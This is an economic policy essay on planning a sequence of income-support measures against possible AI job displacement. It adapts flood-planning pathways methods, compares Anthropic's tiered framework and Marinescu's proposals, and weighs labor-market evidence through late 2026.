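| Measure | Cost if AI's effect is mild | Saving if it is severe | Lead time | Reversible? | Rating and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More survey questions on AI use and faster access to job records | Small; the data have other uses | Potentially large, if officials act on them | Months to start, years to build a baseline | Yes | **No-regret**: ordinary uses probably cover the cost |
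| Accepting licenses from states with similar standards | Very small | Modest; it opens jobs but does not create them | One legislative session | Mostly | **No-regret**: people can move for work in any future |
| Modern UI payment systems | Purchase price, less savings on staff and errors | Large for people who qualify for benefits | Several years | No, but the system stays useful | **Low-regret**, or no-regret if everyday savings cover the price |
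| Wage insurance, starting with trials | Low, because few people claim | Moderate while lower-paid jobs exist; little for people who find none | Short once a law passes | Yes, within about two years | **Low-regret**: US results are good, Canadian ones weak |
| Short courses tied to vacancies | Moderate; some employers would have trained people anyway | Moderate in a temporary shock, small in a lasting one | Months with a proven provider | Yes, year by year | **Low-regret**: vacancies limit how much money it can waste |
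| Shorter training for licenses | Small where mistakes are cheap, high where they are dangerous | Modest | Months to a year or more | Only for new applicants | **Low-regret** for safe occupations, a **real gamble** for dangerous ones |
| Permanently larger or longer UI benefits | High, every year | Large for people who qualify | Short if payment systems work | Politically hard | **Real gamble** on AI grounds alone |
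| Mass general retraining | High | Uncertain; skills may become obsolete and jobs may be scarce | Years | Partly; students cannot recover their time | **Real gamble**: it depends on guessing which skills will last |
| Universal services on the scale of Medicare for everyone | Very high | Large, including for people who never work again | Years | Very hard | **Real gamble**: it suits a lasting shock and costs most if none comes |

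## Adaptive pathways: planning a sequence of measures

Wage insurance, short courses and faster benefit payments look like sensible first steps, but they would not be enough if a severe shock lasted for years. A government that adopts them still has to decide what to do next and when to start preparing. Flood and water supply planners have developed a method for this. For each measure, they work out in advance what conditions would make it inadequate and what could then replace it.

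### How the method works

The method grew out of two others. One is adaptive policymaking, which Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed in 2001. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how adaptive policymaking works. Planners state their aim, make a basic plan and look for ways it could fail. They add measures to reduce those weaknesses, choose signposts and triggers, and prepare responses for later. A signpost is an indicator that helps planners tell which future is arriving. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared measure starts or stops.

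Suppose the basic plan is wage insurance. Planners could cap the payment from the start to limit the risk that employers offer lower wages. They could also draft a longer unemployment benefit as a hedge against a shortage of jobs. If too many people missed the deadline for finding work, planners could extend the deadline. If displaced workers stopped finding jobs at all, the plan's main assumption would be false and planners would have to start again.

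Adaptive policymaking offers little guidance on the order of measures. The other method, adaptation pathways, does this with tipping points. A tipping point is the condition beyond which a measure no longer meets its aim, and the word implies no sudden collapse. Haasnoot and colleagues combined the two methods into a process of ten steps, which come down to these:

1. Planners set a measurable aim, such as enough fresh water in nine years out of ten.
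2. They find each measure's tipping point and use scenarios to estimate when it might arrive.
3. They list what could follow each measure and discard sequences that make no sense.
4. They draw the remaining routes as a map, much like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can change to another line.
5. They choose a first step that keeps good later routes open, and begin any preparations those routes need.
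6. They watch the signposts and change course when a trigger fires.

In Haasnoot and colleagues' illustrative map, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Measure A or D would then work for the full 100 years in every scenario. Measure B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again. Measure C would last the full 100 years in all scenarios but one, so choosing it is a risk. A scorecard beside the map compares the cost and side effects of each route.

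The dates need only be roughly right, for example "in about 50 years, and no sooner than 40". This makes the method attractive when people disagree about how fast AI will spread. Someone who expects it to take decades and someone who expects it to take five years can agree that six months of benefits won't cover a twelve-month job search, and disagree only about when such searches will become common.

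The tipping point depends heavily on the aim. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They first estimated that existing arrangements would last about 30 years. Later modeling suggested that this was true only if the country would accept a shortage no more than once a century. If it would accept one every ten years, the arrangements might last about 50 years. Politicians sometimes prefer to keep their aims vague, which makes it impossible to calculate a tipping point.

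### The Thames Estuary plan and its revision

After floods in 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and related defenses, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The barrier is a row of movable gates in east London that close against storm tides. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides.

One measure can postpone another's tipping point. As the sea rises, operators have to close the barrier more often to keep high tides from spilling over the upstream walls, which leaves less time for maintenance. Raising the walls lets higher tides through safely, so the barrier can close less often.

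The Environment Agency, England's flood authority, expects the Thames Barrier to stop giving enough protection in about 2070. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for what follows, including upgrading the barrier, adding areas to store flood water and building a new barrier downstream. Design and construction take so long that the agency must choose by 2040. Until then, it plans to secure rights to the land that every option would need. Three of the options include locks and a second set of gates. The agency cannot justify their cost today, but it expects to need a barrier with both by 2120, whichever option it picks first.

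The Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 and completed its first full revision in 2023. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes most of the changes.

| Item | 2012 plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose what follows the present barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
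| Have it working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Time allowed for planning downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The sea had risen at about the rate the original planners expected, so the 2070 date stood. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the barrier was closing more often, which brought forward the work upstream. The decision date moved because the agency concluded that planning and approval needed more time, and it raised the allowance between decision and operation from 20 years to 30. Experienced planners had underestimated their own lead times even though their forecast of sea level rise was about right.

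They also left the required wall heights unchanged. If projections worsen, the agency will bring the deadlines forward and build to the same heights. A benefits law could likewise fix what people receive under given conditions and leave the date open.

An adaptive plan still needs funding. London's flood plan will cost an estimated £16 billion, and the IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* reports a shortfall. No one can yet say whether pathways planning produces better results than ordinary planning, because there is no identical city that used another method to compare with London. The revision does show that a government agency can change its deadlines decades before they take effect.

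### A pathways map for income support

To draw such a map for income support, a government first needs targets. Suppose it aims for at least half of the people who claim unemployment insurance (UI) to find work before their benefits end, and for at least half of all jobless people who want work to be able to get some support.

The first target gives UI a tipping point that anyone can calculate. If a jobless person has the same chance *f* of finding work each month, the share still searching after *n* months is

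$$(1-f)^n$$

With six months of benefits, half of claimants run out of benefits when *f*, the monthly chance of finding a job, falls to about 11 percent. Extending benefits to 12 months lowers this tipping point to 5.6 percent, and extending them to three years lowers it to 1.9 percent. Longer benefits therefore delay the tipping point, but they still fail if the job market gets bad enough. The real tipping points probably come sooner, because people's chances of finding work tend to fall the longer they search.

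The unemployment rate may not show that UI has passed this point. If 1.3 percent of workers lose their jobs and 25 percent of jobless people find work each month, unemployment settles at 4.9 percent, and only 18 percent of searches outlast six months of benefits. If the monthly rates are instead 0.5 percent and 10 percent, unemployment is slightly lower, at 4.8 percent, but 53 percent of searches outlast the benefits.

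Extending benefits does not help meet the second target. If 55 of every 100 jobless people are graduates, freelancers or others who never qualified, UI can reach at most 45 of the 100, however long it lasts. The United States arguably misses this target already, since usually only a minority of its unemployed draw benefits. A government in this position needs a payment that does not depend on past wages, and could need it before it needs longer UI.

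Financing has its own tipping point. US employers pay for most UI through taxes on wages. If *b* is the average benefit, *w* the average wage, *U* the number of recipients and *E* the number of workers, the tax rate that covers the cost is

$$t = \frac{b}{w} \times \frac{U}{E}$$

If benefits are half the average wage, the rate is 5 percent with ten workers for every recipient and 12.5 percent with four. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* makes the general point that contributions shrink just as claims rise.

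A fall in labor's share of income causes this strain only if total wages also fall or people expect benefits to keep up with the economy. If output rises by half while labor's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, total wages still grow by 12.5 percent. But if benefits rose with output, the tax rate would have to rise from 5 to 6.7 percent, even if nobody else lost a job. The tipping point is the highest rate that legislators and employers will accept.

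The map below combines these conditions. Its lead times are rough judgments of how long it takes from the decision to prepare a measure until people receive money.

| Measure | Stops meeting its aim when | What can follow | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UI | Typical searches outlast about six months, or most jobless people never qualified | Longer UI for the first problem, a payment without a work requirement for the second | None for current benefits; several years to replace old computer systems |
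| Longer UI | Displacement lasts for years | A flat income floor | Months after a law passes, or longer with old systems |
| Payment for people who never qualified | Recipients still cannot find work after years | A flat income floor | One to three years, because agencies have no wage records to work from |
| Income floor paid from wage taxes | The necessary tax rate becomes unacceptable | The same floor, paid from taxes on consumption, capital or AI use | One to three years |
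| Income floor paid from broader taxes | Revenue falls short or voters withdraw support | Income from publicly or widely owned capital | Two to five years for a new tax |
| Widely owned capital | Returns fall below what people need | A larger tax-funded floor | Decades |

On most routes, the last measure takes the longest to prepare. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want experiments with universal capital ownership to start now, because such ownership would take several decades to spread widely. That lead time justifies small early deposits, just as it justifies securing land in the Thames plan.

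A good first step on this map is a payment system that can change benefit amounts quickly and pay people who have no wage record, because almost every route uses one. A system built only for workers who can prove they lost their job to AI would be a worse start, because adding graduates later would mean rebuilding it.

One measure can also postpone another's tipping point here. In the first example above, where benefits last six months, ordinary UI remains adequate as long as the monthly chance of finding work stays above 11 percent. Job matching and easier licensing might keep it above that level in a mild shock, but they would do little if there were too few vacancies.

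### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework is the closest published example of such a sequence for AI. It begins with three foundations. Governments would collect better data, partly by requiring AI companies and other firms to report how AI is used and how it affects their staff. A small government unit, comparable to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, would track AI in each sector and test whether institutions could absorb a shock. Agencies would also modernize the systems that deliver benefits and collect revenue.

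The measures then depend on how bad unemployment gets.

| Tier | Unemployment | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent, with more people changing jobs | Capital accounts; wage insurance; easier licensing; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff; training grants tied to employers; better job matching |
| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer UI that starts automatically in every state; extra help for workers in hard-hit industries; basic needs relief |
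| 3 | Above historical peaks | Still longer UI; larger wage insurance; wider basic needs relief; new taxes and ways to share income or ownership; more public money for work in the community |

Some Tier 1 measures are cheap preparation, but others, such as the capital accounts, are more ambitious. Account holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and the government could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies.

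In Tier 2, Anthropic would start by changing Extended Benefits, a US program created in 1970 that adds weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) when a state's unemployment is high. Congress has repeatedly had to supplement it with emergency extensions. A new program, basic needs relief, would pay displaced workers who have used up their UI and people entering the job market who cannot find work after a documented search. Those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as elder care, would get more.

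Anthropic is much less sure about Tier 3. As people went years without work, it would base benefits less on past wages and move them toward a common floor, since it becomes harder to defend paying a former executive several times as much as a former cashier. It lists possible sources of money, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, and possible ways to distribute it, such as a universal basic income and a public fund that owns shares in AI. Anthropic does not yet advocate any of these and wants to fund research on them.

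Anthropic also says it would want some measures from the first two tiers withdrawn as Tier 3 approached, because they tie income to jobs. Tax credits for retaining staff are an obvious candidate. But wage insurance also pays only people who have jobs, and Anthropic would make it larger in Tier 3. One can defend the increase as help for those who still find work, though it seems somewhat inconsistent with withdrawing measures that tie income to jobs.

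As a pathways plan, the framework has a sequence and sensible early preparations but lacks most of the tipping points. Its tiers describe the severity of the shock, triggered mainly by unemployment, and do not establish when each measure would fail. As the job-finding example showed, more than half of job searches could outlast unemployment insurance while unemployment stayed below 5 percent. Graduates could also need basic needs relief well before Tier 2. Anthropic also asks governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, which could reveal some of these problems.

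The top threshold is also ambiguous. US unemployment peaked at nearly 15 percent in April 2020 and, by most estimates, at about 25 percent in 1933. A government would need to know which peak Anthropic means and how long unemployment would have to stay above it. The framework covers AI that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within roughly a year, so it will need revising by mid-2027 in any case.

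Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the outcome. Generous public support would make fast adoption easier to accept, and accounts holding AI shares would give millions of voters a stake in AI companies' profits. Other proposals would cost Anthropic money or restrict what it can do, including reporting rules, taxes on AI use and, in a severe shock, uniform rules to slow displacement. However, the taxes are only candidates for the last tier, and the public would pay most of the cost until then.

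AI Frontiers' roadmap arranges similar measures by date, with wage insurance and retraining in the near term, tax reform in the medium term and shared capital in the long term. It treats the patient and alarmed views of AI as describing successive stages of one transition, so its schedule depends on a forecast. If demand for labor recovered after the first stage, a government following the roadmap would still move on to the later measures, whereas one following a pathways plan would keep the measures it had.

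### Marinescu's two safety nets

In her essay *Resilient by Design* (*The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), University of Pennsylvania labor economist Ioana Marinescu proposes putting two programs in place at once rather than in strict sequence. AI Adjustment Insurance, modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), would combine longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount in cash, whether or not they work, funded by a tax on the digital sector.

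The government could run both programs and shift money toward the dividend if the lost jobs did not return. It would then not have to decide early whether the losses were temporary or lasting.

In Fradkin and Benzell's podcast interview *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, Marinescu gives several reasons to legislate before any AI shock to jobs. Political decisions take a long time, and insurance is worth more to people who know they have it. Agreement may also be easier while nobody knows who will win or lose, because people who have already made fortunes from AI may be less willing to share.

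Her insurance is a cause-specific program, so applicants must prove that a named cause was responsible for their job loss. Marinescu suggests that officials could look at whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer recently invested in it. She accepts that they would wrongly include some people and exclude others. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* rejects the whole approach, arguing that nobody knows which workers AI will hurt and that a general safety net could respond to any shock. That objection is strong for the basic benefits on the pathways map, where proof of cause only adds delay, but weaker for the dividend, which requires no proof.

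Fradkin's objection to the dividend is that people could lose their jobs long before AI makes the country rich enough to support them. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year for five years. In an economy of $30 trillion with 270 million adults, taxing away all the extra output would then provide about $230 a month for each adult. In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where output is 32 percent higher, taxing a quarter of the gain would provide about $740 a month.

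Marinescu proposes starting with a tax close to zero and scaling it up if jobs disappear. She would invest the revenue in a fund and pay out the returns. A tax that raised $30 billion a year for five years would build a fund of about $150 billion, and a 4 percent return on it would give each adult only about $22 a year. The main benefit would be that the government already had a working tax, a fund and a list of people to pay, which would cut years from the time needed to launch a larger program.

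Marinescu sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, and Anthropic cites her essay as a source for the digital dividend idea. The similarity between the two plans is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

### Where the comparison with sea level fails

Income support changes the job market it is meant to respond to, whereas a higher flood wall does not change the tide, though it may encourage people to build behind it. Longer benefits can make people search less hard for work. Marinescu argues that this matters little when jobs are scarce, because a vacancy that one person does not apply for goes to somebody else. By the same reasoning, help with job searches works when a few people get it but stops working when everyone in a town does. A small trial may therefore be a poor guide to a measure's tipping point at full scale.

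A government's response can also distort the signposts it monitors. If 550 people are employed and 75 are looking for work, unemployment is 12 percent. If 25 of those 75 then enter full-time training and stop looking, the rate falls to 8.3 percent, even though nobody has found a job. A plan that relied on a 10 percent threshold would now call for less support.

Flood planners can also assume that the sea will keep rising for as long as they need to plan. But demand for labor might recover, as it does after about nine years in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations. A pathway for income support therefore needs to be reversible, with conditions for ending each measure, although reversing a measure is politically harder than moving on to the next one.

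The largest difference is speed. The sea in the Thames Estuary rose by an average of 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). At that rate, it rises about 11 centimeters in the 30 years allowed for a new barrier, so the Environment Agency can review its indicators every five years and still have time to act. Job losses, however, may come in bursts. AI Frontiers' roadmap cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of the jobs lost to automation disappear in the first year of recessions, so a steady trend could be of little use for predicting when a measure will fail.

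Even a steady rise in unemployment would leave little time to act. If unemployment climbed evenly from 4.5 percent at the start of 2028 to 12 percent at the end of 2030, roughly as in the extreme scenario, it would pass 10 percent in March 2030. To be ready by then, a program with a one-year lead time would have to begin when unemployment was 7.5 percent, and one with a two-year lead time when it was 5 percent, a rate that would still look ordinary. A program that takes three years would have to begin in March 2027, before the rise started.

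## Signposts: what to watch and what it shows now

A program that takes two years to build may have to begin while unemployment still looks normal, so planners need indicators that change before the unemployment rate does. In December 2026, AI systems are improving very fast and young people are struggling to get hired in some occupations, but US unemployment is lower than a year ago.

### What makes a good signpost

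A good signpost moves early, separates the futures, is hard to manipulate and arrives often enough to act on.

How early an indicator must move depends on how long the policy response takes to set up. An indicator that moves six months before people lose income is early enough for a training course that can open in three months, but much too late for a payment system that takes three years.

An indicator separates the futures if a reading is much more likely in one future than in another. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

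$$\frac{P(\text{shock}\mid\text{reading})}{P(\text{no shock}\mid\text{reading})} = \frac{P(\text{shock})}{P(\text{no shock})} \times \frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{shock})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{no shock})}$$

Suppose the chance of a job shock by 2030 is 7 percent, the figure used earlier for break-even odds, and graduate hiring then falls. If hiring would fall in 60 percent of futures with a shock and 50 percent of those without one, the chance of a shock rises only to 8.3 percent. If it would fall in just 10 percent of futures without a shock, the chance rises to 31 percent. In the illustrative loss table, preparing for a temporary shock is worthwhile when the chance of a shock is above 10 percent, so the fall in hiring would justify preparing only in the second case.

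Manipulation is a particular problem for tests of AI. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, without the knowledge of the mathematicians who wrote them. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking. Employers can also distort what they disclose, for example by blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

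Frequent data help only if they are not too noisy. Monthly changes in US payrolls during 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Averaging over three months reduces this noise but delays the signal.

### From capability to outcomes

Before AI can displace a worker, it has to be able to do the work, an employer has to adopt it, and the employer has to change how it assigns tasks or hires. Each step has its own indicators. Those for later steps are closer to the harm but give less warning.

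| Kind of signpost | Examples | How early it moves | Main weakness | How often it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Scores on reasoning tests; length of tasks AI completes alone | Possibly years before job losses | Fast progress is compatible with mild and severe futures | With each major model |
| Adoption by firms | Share of businesses or employees using AI; share of tasks it handles | Months to years | Most surveys count light and heavy use alike | Several times a year |
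| Tasks and hiring | Hiring by age and occupation; job postings | Months | Interest rates and the business cycle also affect it | Monthly in payroll data |
| Outcomes | Employment, participation, wages, labor's share of income | During the harm or after it | Late, with many possible causes | Monthly for jobs, quarterly for labor's share |

Of the signposts, AI capability has changed the most. Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 jumped this year, yet US unemployment was lower in November than a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that leading capability benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high for the tests to measure further progress.

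Labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to pay, can reveal a change that employment figures miss. If output rises 8 percent and total pay rises 2 percent, a labor share of 60 percent falls to about 57 percent, even if nobody loses a job. But statisticians publish the figure only quarterly and later revise it, and it also moves with profits over the business cycle.

### How much employers use AI

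A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 percent of employees in the third quarter said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily.

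These figures are compatible because one counts firms and the other counts people. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, only 10 percent of firms use it, but 91 percent of workers are at a firm that does. The 16 percent who use AI daily are probably a better guide to displacement than the 53 percent, many of whom barely use it. Even daily use doesn't show whether AI is helping someone work or taking over the work.

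In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. It starts with tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, then counts those for which people use Anthropic's model Claude often enough at work. Uses that keep a person involved count half as much as fully automated ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent.

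That gap is a promising signpost because it would narrow if employers began to hand work over to AI quickly. But it depends on Anthropic's customers, so a task that people do with a rival's model would count as uncovered, and coverage could rise simply because Anthropic gained market share.

### Should labor policy wait for measured effects?

Sarma and colleagues argue in their 2026 RAND report that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security policy should respond to AI's capabilities, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Labor policy can respond to how employers use AI, as measured by displacement, wages and productivity.

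A past forecast supports this view. Anthropic's economists cite a prominent study that judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. A government that had started paying benefits because of that study would have paid mostly people who kept their jobs.

One objection is that outcomes arrive too late, and Sarma and colleagues concede much of it. Their graduated approach assumes that disruption takes years, but they accept that AI could displace people suddenly if it automated a broad range of office work. They also say that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits need years of legislative and administrative work, so governments must build them in advance. In their view, a wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment makes sense only if advanced AI is a long way off.

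The RAND argument is therefore good for payments but weak for preparation. Benefits are expensive and fairly quick to start once the systems exist, so paying them can depend on measured harm. Preparation costs little but takes a long time, so evidence about AI capability and adoption can justify it before anyone has lost a job. This still leaves open how much measured harm should trigger payments.

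### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could speed up and divides the ranking into five groups.

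From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

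By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The 16 percent that Tawil cites came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events at individual firms, so it is not the right baseline for judging how much the gap has grown.

Employers appear to be hiring fewer young people, with no sign that they are dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Base pay has barely changed. Total employment at the ADP firms grew about 6 percent over the period, and about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement.

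Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. They use Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation, and the association weakens with age. Use that helps people do tasks had no such association. They call their results descriptive and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect.

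Two other studies find something similar. Using the government's monthly household survey, Anthropic's economists found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14 percent lower, on average, after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The result is only just statistically significant, and the young people who weren't hired may have gone back to school or taken other jobs. TechInformed notes that Anthropic later corrected its chart of these hiring rates because the labels of the two groups were reversed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

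### Studies that find no clear effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks a broader measure, the occupational mix (the share of workers in each occupation). It reasons that large-scale automation would shrink the share in the most vulnerable jobs. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that the labor market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update on October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

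*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among recent graduates, the people most at risk, in June, July and August 2026. New graduates look for work in summer, and 2026 may be the first year when enough employers used AI for an effect to appear. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young workers without a degree.

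They then added people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job, whom the official rate excludes. This raised recent graduates' measured unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the wider rate did not rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026 and calls their job market the most challenging in years. Their unemployment was already high, so a hard job market now does not necessarily make 2026 a turning point.

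Anthropic's own study also found no clear rise in unemployment. It compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no measured exposure, and the gap between their unemployment rates barely changed. But the method could detect only changes of about one percentage point or more. In a US labor force of roughly 172 million, one percent of the most exposed quarter is about 430,000 people, so a few hundred thousand could have lost work to AI without producing a statistically significant result.

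### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they make up 8 percent of an occupation and their employment is 19 percent lower than it would have been, total employment in the occupation is only about 1.5 percent lower. That would be hard to see in Yale's occupational mix. A young person who is never hired may also stay in school or take a job in a restaurant, and neither shows up as unemployment.

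The studies also define exposure differently. Most of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results use ratings of what language models could do in theory, while Anthropic uses its record of what people do with Claude. An occupation can rank high on one measure and low on the other. This difference probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures and got similar results for young workers.

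Interest rates are a more serious rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the estimated gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded before 2020, when higher rates mainly hurt goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on office work.

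Some employers had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which overhiring does not easily explain, and the decline continued into 2026. Removing technology firms and computing occupations hardly changes the result.

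Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 to 9 points and is only weakly significant. Nobody has settled which figure is better. The 9-point figure is better if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or if demand for them fell for reasons other than AI. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure, and the 18-point figure is better.

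It is also unclear how well ADP's customers represent the country. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the equivalent gap from 2022 to 2024 was 2 points and indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, but disagree on education, health and public administration.

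The evidence makes it likely that young people are finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, but it could be a small part. Junior hiring is still a poor signpost for telling the possible futures apart, because it could fall even if AI never did much else to the labor market.

A spread to older workers or a rise in dismissals would be more informative. The gap for ages 26 to 30 is 5 points and not statistically significant among firms ADP has served since 2018, but 7 points and significant among firms it has served since 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from the California Policy Lab, based on unemployment insurance claims, of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

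### The November jobs report

The US jobs report of December 4, 2026 shows how hard outcomes can be to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Gould (2026), in *A weakening labor market*, notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its September estimate by 57,000 jobs and its October estimate by 21,000.

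Payrolls and unemployment come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households. In the household survey, the number of unemployed people fell by about 200,000, almost entirely because the labor force shrank by 178,000, while employment rose by 22,000. If those 178,000 people had been in the labor force and looking for work, the unemployment rate would have stayed at about 4.1 percent.

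The yearly figures look much the same. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.5 percent, or 7.8 million people, a year earlier, compared with 6.9 million now. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the same year. Together, these figures mean that the number of people with jobs fell by perhaps 100,000 while the unemployment rate fell by half a point. The annual comparison is rough because statisticians update their population estimates every January.

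Aging and immigration are the leading explanations. More people are retiring and fewer are arriving, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. If *u* is the unemployment rate and Δ*F* the change in the labor force, employment can change by

$$(1-u)\,\Delta F$$

without moving the rate. In November that was a loss of about 171,000 jobs.

Over longer periods, economists call this number breakeven job growth. *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects the estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put it at about 250,000 jobs a month at its peak in 2023 and at minus 3,000 in late 2025, mainly because of lower immigration. Bank of America puts it at about 20,000 now, and Oxford Economics put it at about 50,000 in August. A loss of 6,000 jobs is near the low end of these estimates, so it would have drawn little attention if forecasters had not expected a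 much higher number.

A shortage of workers does not explain everything, because it should push wages up. Hourly pay rose only 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest since May 2021 and less than the 3.7 percent inflation rate. About 1.9 million people, or 28 percent of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Lichtenberg reports that this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Slow pay growth and long searches suggest that employers' demand for workers has slowed too. That could have several causes, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation.

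Forecasters and analysts disagree about the same report. Rainey quotes one economist who called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it, and another who called it "shockingly weak". A third expects job growth to stay slow and higher productivity to make up for it, which is the view most compatible with an AI effect.

The industries that lost jobs do not look like AI's first targets, though. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Cooks, bartenders and dishwashers have no observed exposure to AI in Anthropic's data. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing grow, so AI may even have added jobs there. Insurance is a better place to look for displacement because it is mostly office work. Carbonaro reports that insurance employment has fallen for 13 months in a row, but other pressures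 on insurers could also explain that.

Labor force participation is the easiest figure to misread. It was 61.8 percent in November. The Forecasting Research Institute's economists expected it to decline under rapid AI progress, and if their expected decline followed a straight line from 2025 to 2030, participation would be 61.9 percent in 2026. The actual figure nearly matches, but retirement and immigration could account for most of the fall.

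Planners can partly separate these explanations with more detailed figures. Looking only at participation among people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of retirement. If people were giving up on finding work because of AI, more of those outside the labor force would say they want a job, and a growing share would have last worked in exposed occupations. Fairlie and Wu's wider measure, one such test, had not risen significantly for recent graduates by August.

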